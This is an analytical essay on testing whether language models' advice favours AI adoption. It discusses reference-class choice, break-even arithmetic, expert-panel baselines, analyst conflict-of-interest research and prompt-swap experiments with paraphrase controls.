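A clinic that buys a chatbot is starting an IT project, running an AI pilot, taking out a software subscription and adopting a general-purpose technology early (one that, like electricity, spreads to most industries). Each description puts the purchase in a different class with its own success rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of it arise for all the main accounts of probability, including those that don't define probabilities as frequencies. An analyst who calls a 30% estimate a personal degree of belief still faces the problem, because that belief depends on which facts about the clinic the analyst takes into account.

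Even a single report can give very different rates. This table applies the figures in *The GenAI Divide* to the earlier project, which costs 100 and returns 400 if it succeeds.

| Reference class | Success rate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations, task-specific tools | 5% | −80 |
| Organisations that investigated such a tool | 8% | −67 |
| Organisations that piloted such a tool | 25% | 0 |
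| Tools that organisations built themselves | 33% | +32 |
| Tools from outside partners | 67% | +168 |
| Organisations that piloted a general-purpose chatbot | 80% | +220 |

An analyst who wanted to show that a model's advice was slanted towards AI could cite the first row, and a vendor could cite the last in reply. The rows also define success differently. The fourth and fifth rows, from a later part of the MIT NANDA report, count tools that reached deployment, while the 25% rate for pilots requires a marked effect. Under a single definition, the overall rate should fall between the rates for internal builds (a third) and outside tools (two-thirds), but the pilot rate is lower than both.

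Some of these classes are easy to rule out. Goedecke (2025), in *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, raises the success rate from 5% to 8% by excluding organisations that never investigated a tool, since they can't have failed with one. He also doubts that organisations that investigated a tool and then declined it should count. Neither group shows what would have happened if it had gone ahead. A clinic deciding whether to buy a tool needs the success rate among organisations that tried one.

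General-purpose technology is also a poor reference class, because it contains hardly any failures. Steam power, electricity and computers are called general-purpose because they spread through the economy. Raynovich acknowledges a similar fault in his own database, which was compiled by looking for successes and holds more than 130 published cases of firms that reported gains from AI.

Of the remaining classes, a good one groups projects by what affects their results. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* quotes RAND's reasons for distinguishing AI projects from traditional information systems, such as costly labour, heavy capital requirements and complex algorithms. Those reasons apply to a hospital that trains its own diagnostic model, but hardly to a clinic that pays a monthly fee for a finished chatbot. That clinic has more in common with one that subscribes to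 any other software.

Projects could also be grouped by how heavily connected they are, based on Flyvbjerg and colleagues' explanation for large overruns. The researchers simulated systems of 300 components. Most components had few or no connections, but one was connected to 75 others and another to 25. In each run, a single component went over budget and passed the problem to those connected to it. The simulated overruns followed a power law much like the real ones. If that mechanism is right, a scheduling tool that must work with the clinic's medical records, billing and telephone systems belongs with other heavily connected projects, whether or not it contains AI, but a chatbot that staff use in a browser does not.

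An analyst can test the choice of reference class on past purchases whose results are known, by predicting each result from the failure rate of the other purchases in each candidate class and comparing the Brier scores. If splitting AI projects from other software doesn't improve the predictions, there is little reason to split them. The difference between outside tools and internal builds might disappear in a comparison of similar firms. The MIT NANDA report cautions that organisations that buy may have more capable purchasing departments than organisations that build.

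Narrow classes have few members, so the analyst often has to combine a narrow class with a broad one. If 6 of 10 similar clinics succeeded and the rate for all software purchases is 30%, neither 60% nor 30% is a good estimate. One compromise treats the broad rate as if it were worth a certain number of extra cases, say 20, and gives

(6 + 20 × 0.30) / (10 + 20) = 40%.

The right estimate depends on how much success rates vary between narrow classes. If they vary a lot, the broad rate should get less weight, which moves the estimate towards 60%.

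Choosing a reference class still requires judgement. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as both art and science, and identifies finding projects with valid data as the hardest part of the method. Flyvbjerg adds that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies, which have few precedents, but he says most projects are new only to the people carrying them out. The vendor of a clinic's first chatbot in 2026, for example, may have already installed it in hundreds of other clinics. The most useful reference class may therefore be the vendor's full list of customers, if the vendor will disclose the ones that left.

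### When most projects fail and the advice is sound

Even if most AI projects fail, a model that recommends them isn't necessarily slanted, though critics of enthusiastic advice often argue that it must be. A project is worth trying if its chance of success exceeds the break-even probability, which depends on costs and payoffs that a failure rate leaves out. These omissions matter most when a firm can try a tool cheaply before committing to it.

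Take the project that costs 100 and returns 400, and assume that only 5% of such projects work. Buying the tool outright loses 80 on average. Now add a pilot that costs 10 and reveals whether the tool works, so that the firm pays the 100 only when it does. The average gain is

−10 + 0.05 × (400 − 100) = 5.

A model that recommended this pilot to every firm would be giving sound advice, even though firms would abandon 95% of the pilots. At a success rate of 25%, the pilot would be worth 65.

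Real pilots are less reliable. If the pilot also approves 20% of the tools that don't work, the firm spends 100 on each of them with no return, and the average result at a 5% success rate falls from a gain of 5 to a loss of 14. At a 25% success rate, the average is still a gain of 50. So when 95% of tools fail, whether a pilot is worthwhile depends on how well it is run.

Counts of abandoned pilots also need careful interpretation, because pilots are meant to let firms drop tools that don't work. A firm that never abandons a pilot may be very good at choosing tools, or it may be unable to admit a mistake. An analyst who scores a model's advice should therefore record "run a trial" and "buy it for everyone" as separate answers, since the same failure rate can support running a trial and count against buying the tool for everyone.

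The argument from past projects is stronger when costs can run far over budget. A project that has a budget of 100 and is certain to work and return 150 gains 50 at the median cost ratio of 1.0, but at the mean ratio of 1.8 it costs 180 and loses 30. A model's prediction that the project will most likely come in on budget would be correct, but a firm that relied on such predictions for many similar projects would lose money.

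Projects that exceed twice their budget make up 10.6% of the sample but account for roughly half of the mean cost-to-budget ratio of 1.8. On the fitted curve, their average ratio is 2 × 1.3 / 0.3, or about 8.7, so they contribute about 0.9 to the mean. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the tail is so fat that no stable average exists, in which case a larger sample could easily have a higher mean.

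The choice of class also matters here, because the mean ratio was 1.4 for private-sector projects and 2.1 for public-sector ones. The project that returns 150 would gain 10 on average at the private-sector ratio and lose 60 at the public-sector one. These means also count every project equally, so a $1,500 job that runs far over budget has as much influence as a hospital system would. The means are therefore a rough guide to what a large project will cost.

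Even a favourable average may not reassure a small organisation. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite the American retailer Kmart and the British car-glass company Auto Windscreens, which both went bankrupt partly because they couldn't manage large IT projects. A model that recommends a project with no spending limit or end date to a firm of that kind deserves more suspicion than one that recommends a subscription the firm can cancel. A fixed price removes most of the risk of extreme overruns in installation costs, but it doesn't cover staff time, and a tool that charges by use can go over budget every month.

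### Failing compared with what?

Advice to adopt AI is also advice against the alternatives, which can fail too. Goedecke argues that AI projects fail about as often as other business IT projects. He compares the 95% figure with failure rates of 84% from one study of IT projects, 61% from the 2015 CHAOS report, and 98% from the same report for large, complex projects. He also remarks that nobody dismisses databases as hype when a database project fails. RAND's sentence, however, implies that ordinary IT projects fail only about half as often as AI projects.

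Neither comparison is reliable. The CHAOS definition of success that Goedecke quotes requires a project to finish within a reasonable time, stay within budget and satisfy its users, while the definition behind the 95% figure requires a marked effect on productivity or profit. Many CHAOS successes might not meet the second definition, and some late and expensive projects might. Goedecke also points out that the average private-sector business IT project lasts 2.4 years, much longer than the period after which the MIT NANDA report measured returns. A fair comparison would follow AI and other projects at similar firms for the same length of time and judge them by the same definition.

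Even a sound comparison of failure rates wouldn't settle which option to recommend. If AI projects fail 80% of the time and ordinary ones 40%, as RAND's sentence suggests, then ordinary projects are three times as likely to succeed. Suppose each costs 100 and the ordinary software returns 250 when it works, for an average gain of 50. The AI tool would have to return 750 when it works to match that average. Some AI tools may do that, for instance by taking over work that ordinary software can't do, but a model that recommends one should be able to explain where the 750 would come from.

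Doing nothing also has a cost, which surveys of failed projects don't record. Suppose the clinic's present booking system is losing its vendor's support and will cost 40 to keep running. An AI tool that costs 100 and has a 20% chance of returning 400 loses 20 on average. If the tool fails, the clinic must also pay the 40 to keep the old system, which raises the average loss to 52, more than the clinic would lose by doing nothing. The ordinary software, which also costs 100 but has a 60% chance of returning 250, gains 34 on average after including the same 40 if it fails.

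## Asking a panel of experts

Another possible baseline is the advice of a panel of experts. A base rate gives every clinic in a reference class the same chance of success until someone adjusts it for a particular clinic, and experts can make that adjustment by reading the details. An analyst gives the experts and the model the same cases and checks whether the model recommends AI more often than the experts do.

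The cases should be real decisions, described as the firm saw them at the time, with the price, the staff, the state of the records and the alternatives on offer. Each expert works alone, chooses whether to buy, run a trial, wait or decline, and estimates the chance that the purchase will pay for itself by a set date. The experts don't see the model's answer, which could influence theirs, and they can't consult a chatbot, because the analyst would then be comparing the model partly with itself.

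Asking for both a recommendation and a probability helps show why the experts and the model disagree. Suppose a tool's break-even probability is 40%. If the experts estimate a 30% chance of success and decline, while the model estimates 50% and recommends the tool, they disagree about the facts. If the model also gives 30% but still recommends the tool, it is applying a lower threshold, perhaps because its advice favors adopting new technology early. If the two estimates differed but were both above the threshold, the recommendations would match, and the disagreement would show only in the probabilities.

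*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes a blinded panel of professionals, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, who rated advice from language models and Reddit users about everyday well-being rather than AI adoption. Such ratings show which advice professionals prefer, but an expert might give high marks to a well-written case for an AI tool they would have advised against buying. To detect slant, the experts have to make their own recommendations.

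### How many experts it takes

If 11 of 20 experts advise a firm to adopt a tool, the panel's rate is 55%. Treating the panel as a random sample of qualified people gives a 95% interval of

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 20),

or about 33% to 77%. A model that says "adopt" in 75% of its runs on the same case falls inside the interval, so the analyst can't tell it apart from the experts. It is close to the edge, though. The Wilson method, which is usually more accurate for small samples, gives 34% to 74% and just excludes it. A verdict of slant shouldn't depend on which formula the analyst picked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 55% and 75%, the analyst would need about 40 experts.

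Adding cases improves the panel's estimate less than the number of recommendations suggests, because some experts will be enthusiastic about nearly every tool and others about hardly any. Suppose twenty experts each judge 100 firms, producing 2,000 recommendations. They recommend buying for 60 firms on average, and their individual totals have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the panel's average is 20/√20, or about 4.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 51 to 69. The model in the first section's example, which recommended buying to 70 firms when the panel's figure was 60, would be just outside that interval. With ten experts it would be inside, however many firms they judged, because the uncertainty comes from who happened to be on the panel.

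A model can differ from the panel's average and still resemble an ordinary member. With the same spread, about three experts in ten would advise more than 70 firms to buy. If the model were no different from a randomly chosen expert, its total would be the highest among the 20 experts and the model one time in 21, or about 5% of the time. With 20 experts, the analyst can therefore call the model unusually favorable to AI only if its total is higher than every expert's.

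That standard seems too lenient for a chatbot that millions of people use. Firms that consult different experts get advice that leans in different directions, and these leanings partly cancel out across the economy, but firms that consult the same model all get advice that leans the same way. The panel's average is therefore the better baseline for judging the model's overall effect.

### When experts disagree with one another

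Experts who judge the same material often disagree. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored managerial advice, and the average correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.158, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Nearly all the scores were close to the top of the scale, so they varied little, which probably lowered the correlation.

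A language model scored the same advice, and its scores correlated better with the experts' average than the experts' scores did with one another's. That comparison flatters the model. Averaging 16 people cancels much of their individual noise, so almost any competent judge would correlate better with the average than with a single person. If *r* is the typical correlation between two experts, another ordinary expert should have a correlation with the average of the 16 of

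(4 × *r*) / √(1 + 15 × *r*),

where 4 is the square root of 16. For *r* = 0.158 this comes to about 0.34, which is the figure the model would have to beat to outperform a typical expert.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar test, in which 50 people with graduate degrees and computing expertise compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. If every pair of reports had split the experts 70 to 30, two experts would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a judge who always sided with the majority would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time. Under that assumption, the model's 68% was close to the highest possible score.

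Low agreement among experts limits a verdict on AI purchases in the same way. If a panel splits 60 to 40 on every case, no adviser can match more than 60% of the individual answers, and a model's failure to match the other 40% may not be an error. Correlation alone can't detect slant, because a judge who adds ten points to every expert estimate still correlates perfectly with the experts.

The reason the experts disagree also matters. To investigate it, the analyst can show each expert a few cases again some weeks later. If they often change their own answers, much of the disagreement is noise, and averaging reduces it. If they repeat their answers but still differ from one another, the panel may contain two schools of thought. If half the experts would recommend a tool to 90 firms out of 100 and the other half to 30, a model that recommends it to 60 matches the panel's average but doesn't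 match the view of either half.

### What existing panels have asked

No one seems to have published a study in which an expert panel judges real AI purchases alongside a model, and none of the three experiments by Trabelsi and colleagues uses such a panel. The largest expert panels on AI provide forecasts about the technology and the economy.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. It includes AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quarter of experts put that chance at 81% and the bottom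 quarter at 30%. The top quarter also forecast that drugs discovered by AI would make up 50% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter forecast 10%. Across all the questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

The panel's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI) are similarly spread out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters'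 median date was 2047.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, an online post, criticised a question about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the question had asked experts to predict what share of panelists would later say that this scenario fitted best. The institute corrected the wording. A panel on AI purchases could cause the same confusion, because the share of experts who say "adopt" isn't the chance that a project will succeed. If every expert gives a project a 60% chance of success and it needs only 50% to break even, all of them should recommend it.

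The experts have been poor at forecasting results on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, and their errors have mostly been in the same direction. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, the set had only 15 problems, according to a note under the post, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

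Other benchmarks support the institute's conclusion. Its earlier research found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Results on some tests were far higher than forecasters had thought likely. Professional superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year.

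In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

Forecasts have also changed quickly. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Over nine months, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. An analyst who compares a new model's answers with a panel's answers from the previous year may mistake a change in expert opinion for slant. The experts and the model should therefore judge the cases at about the same time.

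### Whether AI works and whether to buy it

Experts have underestimated AI's test scores, but these errors don't show that they are too cautious about adopting AI. The outside experts in METR's first trial expected AI to save developers time, and it slowed them down. They weren't the same experts who underestimated the scores, and the trial was small, but the result is still a good reason not to "correct" a panel's advice on purchases upward by the amount it underestimated a benchmark score.

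In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs about AI's capability from beliefs about its effects. They asked people for economic forecasts, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios described what AI could do, leaving respondents to judge how far regulation or integration problems would delay its use. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sample included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

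The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with a typical official or private forecast of 2.0%. Even under rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the economists forecast growth of 3.5%. They expected overall growth to stay near its historical trend partly because adoption would be slow, infrastructure would be a bottleneck, and earlier technologies took a long time to affect the economy.

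Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. An expert's predicted date for AGI is therefore a poor guide to the economic effects they expect, and probably a worse guide to their advice for a particular clinic. That advice depends on whether the tool works with the clinic's records and whether the receptionists will use it.

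Managers know these details about their own firms, but many have little experience with AI. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that more than two-thirds of senior executives use AI in a typical week, for about an hour and a half on average. They estimated that AI had raised their firms' productivity by 0.29% over three years and predicted a rise of 1.4% over the next three. The prediction could be right, since the tools have improved, but managers' earlier forecasts about AI have often exceeded the results.

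A panel on clinic scheduling software should include people who have installed it and people who have run clinics without it. AI researchers would be more useful on questions that depend on what the next generation of models can do, such as whether to wait a year before buying.

### Experts with a stake

The people who know most about AI often earn their living from it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. When asked about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected it to be positive. About three-quarters of the experts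 expected AI to benefit them personally.

The experts may be more positive because they understand the technology better. Their income may also influence them, or people who were already optimistic may have been more likely to choose a career in AI. The survey can't separate these explanations, and its results represent only the experts who replied.

A panel's answers also depend on its mix of men and women and on where its members work. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the respondents must have been men. A panel with equal numbers of men and women would have produced a figure of about 50%. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

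Affiliation may matter less than these figures suggest. In their survey of economic forecasts, Karger and colleagues polled employees of AI companies separately from academic economists and found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreements within them. On a small panel, the choice of individuals could therefore affect the average more than the decision to include or exclude people from AI companies. This may not hold for product advice, since an expert might earn a commission for recommending a product but not for forecasting national growth.

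Critics can also have stakes. A consultant may sell conventional software that competes with the AI tool, and a commentator who has predicted AI's failure for years has a reputation to protect. An employee whose work the tool would automate has an obvious interest in the decision, but also knows best what the work involves. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave a panel of people who know very little.

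It is better to record each expert's interests in advance and group the results by interest. If experts who sell AI recommend it to 75 firms out of 100 and the others recommend it to 45, a model that recommends it to 70 gives advice much like the sellers'. This doesn't show which group is right, but a single average of 60 would hide the resemblance.

### Share recommendations and the returns that followed

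In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) tested advisers for slant without first assembling an impartial panel. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank underwrites the sale, which includes setting the price and finding buyers. Analysts at the same bank may later advise investors on whether to buy the shares. Favourable advice pleases the company and can help the bank win its next sale.

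The study covers companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. It compares 112 "buy" recommendations from analysts at the bank that led the offering with 102 from analysts at other firms. For each recommendation, Michaely and Womack calculated the excess return, the return on the shares minus the return on a portfolio of similarly sized companies.

| Excess return | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
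|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation, mean | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it, mean | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| 12 months after it, mean | −5.3% | +13.1% |
| 12 months after it, median | −11.6% | +3.5% |

Over a year, shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did worse than those recommended by other analysts by 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 points after adjusting for the company's size, its industry and the timing of the recommendation. Underwriters examine a company closely before selling its shares, so their analysts could have had better information than others. If that had been the main influence on their advice, the shares they recommended should have done better. These analysts also tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client would most want support. Investors seem to have trusted their advice less, since prices rose less when the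 recommendations came out, though that difference was not statistically clear. The later returns suggest that investors didn't discount the advice enough.

To check whether underwriting banks had worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. At 12 of the 14 major banks, the recommended shares of other banks' clients did better. If the two kinds of recommendation had been equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have occurred about once in 150 tries.

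The advice was slanted whatever the motive, but none of this proves that the analysts were dishonest. A company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, in which case the bank's analysts sincerely overrate their clients. They may also take what Kahneman calls the inside view of companies they have helped to sell. Michaely and Womack polled 26 finance professionals, and 23 of them, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, found a deliberate response to the conflict of interest the more convincing explanation. But the poll measured opinion, and respondents had already read in the questionnaire that the recommendations were biased.

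Advisers with identical standards can have different average returns, so a gap in returns doesn't prove that their standards differ. For example, two consultants might both recommend any tool with at least a 50% chance of success. If one knows only tools with a 55% or 20% chance, and the other knows only tools with a 90% or 20% chance, their recommendations will succeed 55% and 90% of the time, even though they apply the same threshold. The bank-by-bank comparison reduces this problem only if a bank's own clients were about as promising as the other companies it considered.

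Some later researchers have extended the study by comparing how quickly the two groups of analysts revise their recommendations. An analyst who was sincerely too optimistic at the start should downgrade a company on bad news about as fast as anyone else, unless the analyst is also slow to change their mind. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) widened the definition of a conflict to include companies that a bank hopes to win as clients and services other than share sales, such as advice on mergers. *Conflict of Interest* had counted only the bank that led a company's share sale, so some of its "other analysts" may also have had a reason to please the company.

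*Conflict or Credibility* argues that these conflicts were good for capital markets because a bank's favourable research was a credible sign of good inside information that securities law made too costly to communicate directly. The poor returns on underwriters' recommendations count against that claim for the companies that Michaely and Womack studied. Still, slanted advice can carry information if the people who receive it know about the slant and allow for it.

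An analyst could apply the method to AI by collecting consultants' recommendations of tools they resell and tools they don't, then comparing how many purchases in each group paid off. For a language model, the analyst could compare recommendations of its developer's tools with recommendations of competitors' tools. This would detect a preference for one company's products but not a preference for AI in general, because the major models all come from companies that sell AI. Outcomes would also be harder to obtain than they were for Michaely and Womack, who could look up a share price for nearly every recommendation. The return on a clinic's software appears only in the clinic's own accounts, if anyone calculates it.

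## Swapping AI for another technology in the prompt

A model's advice about other technologies can serve as a baseline for its advice about AI, and it costs far less than a panel of experts. An analyst gives the model pairs of prompts, like the pair in the first section, that differ only in whether they call a product an AI scheduling tool or scheduling software. If the model recommends the AI version more often across many pairs, its advice is slanted towards AI relative to its advice about software.

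A swap test doesn't require an official record or waiting for results, but a model that is equally wrong about AI and the other technology will pass it.

### Matched résumés

The method comes from research on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name that sounded white or African American. The white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in skill couldn't explain the gap.

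We know less about what the employers inferred from the names. A name can suggest how rich or educated someone's parents were, so employers who cared about class could have produced the same gap as employers who cared about race. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for evidence of this and found little, but a similar objection applies to any label. In a prompt, "AI" may suggest that a product is new, expensive, likely to improve or hard to connect to old systems. The swap shows that the label changed the advice, but not which of these associations was responsible.

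Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, ran a matched-résumé test on attitudes to AI. They used a language model to rewrite the self-introductions in 566 real résumés in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one stressed human oversight of it, one mentioned using it without taking a position, and one did not mention it. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé.

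All seven models preferred the neutral mention of AI to no mention. The margin (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons) ranged from 9% for Claude 3 Haiku to 81% for GPT-4o. Expressing trust in AI added much less. Five models preferred the trusting version to the neutral one, mostly by small margins, and Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral one by 34%. If the researchers had compared only the trusting version with the one that left AI out, they could easily have mistaken a reward for mentioning AI for a reward for praising it.

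Mao and colleagues concede that familiarity with AI may be a real qualification, but they also found the preference in résumés for chefs and fitness workers, where AI skills seem barely relevant.

### Rewording alone changes answers

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic problem. Swapping one factor in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, necessarily changes the wording too, and a model may react to any change in wording. There are also several ways to write the same swap, each with its own effect on the model, so "the effect of gender" isn't a single well-defined quantity.

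The researchers demonstrated this with 919 medical questions for which the patient's gender shouldn't matter. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the gender, and to 14.1% when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence. The difference is about seven questions, which could easily be due to chance. Someone who had seen only the 14.9% might have reported that gender affects one diagnosis in seven. With a larger DeepSeek model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference, so gender may have had some effect on that model.

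A fair paraphrase control has to change about as much text as the swap does. On a question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens (words and word fragments) that each swap changed, then had another model paraphrase the original prompt by the same amount, within half a percentage point, with up to 50 attempts. In one case, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

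They then compared the two edits prompt by prompt. For each original prompt, they calculated

Δ = *d*(original, swapped) − *d*(original, paraphrased),

where *d* is the distance between the model's answer probabilities under the two prompts, and is zero if they are identical. A paired test checks whether the average Δ is above zero by more than chance would explain. Suppose a model gives "buy" a probability of 95% in the original, 85% after the swap and 93% after the paraphrase. It would probably answer "buy" all three times, so a count of changed answers would miss the difference, but *d* registers that the swap had a larger effect than the paraphrase.

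The researchers applied this method to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. The reanalysis covered four edits, three yes-or-no questions about care, five measures of change and two Llama models, for a total of 120 tests. The edit had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in only five tests. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added "colorful" language, such as exclamations, and none involved gender.

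That result doesn't prove that gender has no effect. With 100 cases and a strict correction for running many tests, the analysis could have missed a modest one. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the control too demanding. For example, a doctor might take "fairly intense" pain more seriously than "somewhat intense" pain. The method can detect a strong effect, though. When the researchers swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

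Repeating the same prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed significantly more change than repeating the prompt did, but 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than a paraphrase did.

A test of AI advice can keep the swap small by naming the technology once and writing "the project" everywhere else. This matters most when the alternative is hiring staff, because a natural description of two new receptionists would share few words with a description of software. In the MedPerturb work, the paraphrases matched nearly all the edits that changed up to 5% of the text, but only 22% of those that changed more than 20%.

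### Changed answers and net changes

The flip rate, or the share of answers that change, counts every change as positive whatever its direction, so random changes add up. In a signed average, changes towards buying and changes away from it cancel out, so noise alone should leave a result near zero.

| Change to the prompt | From "buy" to "don't buy" | From "don't buy" to "buy" | Flip rate | Net change in "buy" answers |
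|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 7 | 7 | 14% | 0 |
| "AI tool" becomes "software" | 13 | 2 | 15% | −11 |

Slant has a direction, so the net change measures it better than the flip rate, which mainly measures how unstable the advice is. Of the 15 changes, 13 went the same way. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The 15% flip rate is not evidence of slant by itself, and its excess of only one point over the control is not evidence that slant is absent.

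Yang and colleagues found a case of this kind in a collection of professional biographies. Qwen3 models had to decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse", by about 0.5 on average. A shift of that size would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. The effect was real and consistent in direction, but it seldom changed the model's answer because the model was usually close to certain.

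Signed averages still need enough cases. The net change of four answers in the first section's example could come from nine changes one way and five the other. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 42% of the time. With 1,000 firms and the same proportions, the split would be 90 to 50, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

The analyst also needs to control for wording, because a paraphrase can push answers in one direction. The researchers repeated a study in which GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, decided whether to deny patients pain treatment. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly shifted the probability of denial in 13 of 28 comparisons, before any correction for multiple tests, while paraphrasing did so in all 28. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but it takes little effort to write several versions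 of both the AI prompt and the software prompt and average over them, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

### Swapping job titles

Trabelsi and colleagues used a signed average in their title swap. They took 495 matched pairs of jobs, each with one AI title and one non-AI title, and asked eleven models to estimate the salary for each title with each set of job details. This kept the place, industry, occupation code, year and number of positions fixed within each comparison. The models produced 21,780 estimates in total.

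The AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.17% on average, with a confidence interval from 8.99% to 11.35%. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid 2.66% more. Dividing one ratio by the other gives the excess:

1.1017 / 1.0266 ≈ 1.073,

or 7.32% before rounding. The effect was similar for open-weight models (10.54%) and proprietary ones (9.54%).

If the recorded pay is the prevailing wage, which depends little on job title, the true premium could be larger than 2.66% and the excess smaller than 7.32%. This wouldn't affect the 10.17%, which compares two of the models' own estimates and doesn't use recorded pay. That comparison shows that the title affects the prediction, but not what the job would actually pay under the other title.

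The experiment also replaces whole titles, so it doesn't isolate the word "AI". A machine learning engineer and a database engineer do different work, so an employer might have good reasons to pay them differently. The researchers say they would have preferred to change only the AI designation, citing Yang and colleagues on the value of minimal edits, but the records contained too few identical jobs whose titles differed only in that way.

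Invented titles would avoid the shortage. An analyst could compare "product manager" with "AI product manager" while keeping the other job details the same. The analyst would have no matched record of the premium to subtract, but the result would come much closer to the effect of the label. As a control, the analyst could replace one ordinary title with another from the same occupation to see how much predicted pay changes when AI isn't involved.

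### Finding where the advice changes

The prompt in a swap test of adoption advice should state everything that determines whether the project is worthwhile. For example, it could describe the earlier project, which costs 100, returns 400 if it works and breaks even at a 25% chance of success. It would also state that the firm can afford many such projects, has no better use for the money, and got its estimate of the chance of success from an independent review of comparable projects. The project is an AI tool in one version and cloud software, outsourcing or extra staff in the others.

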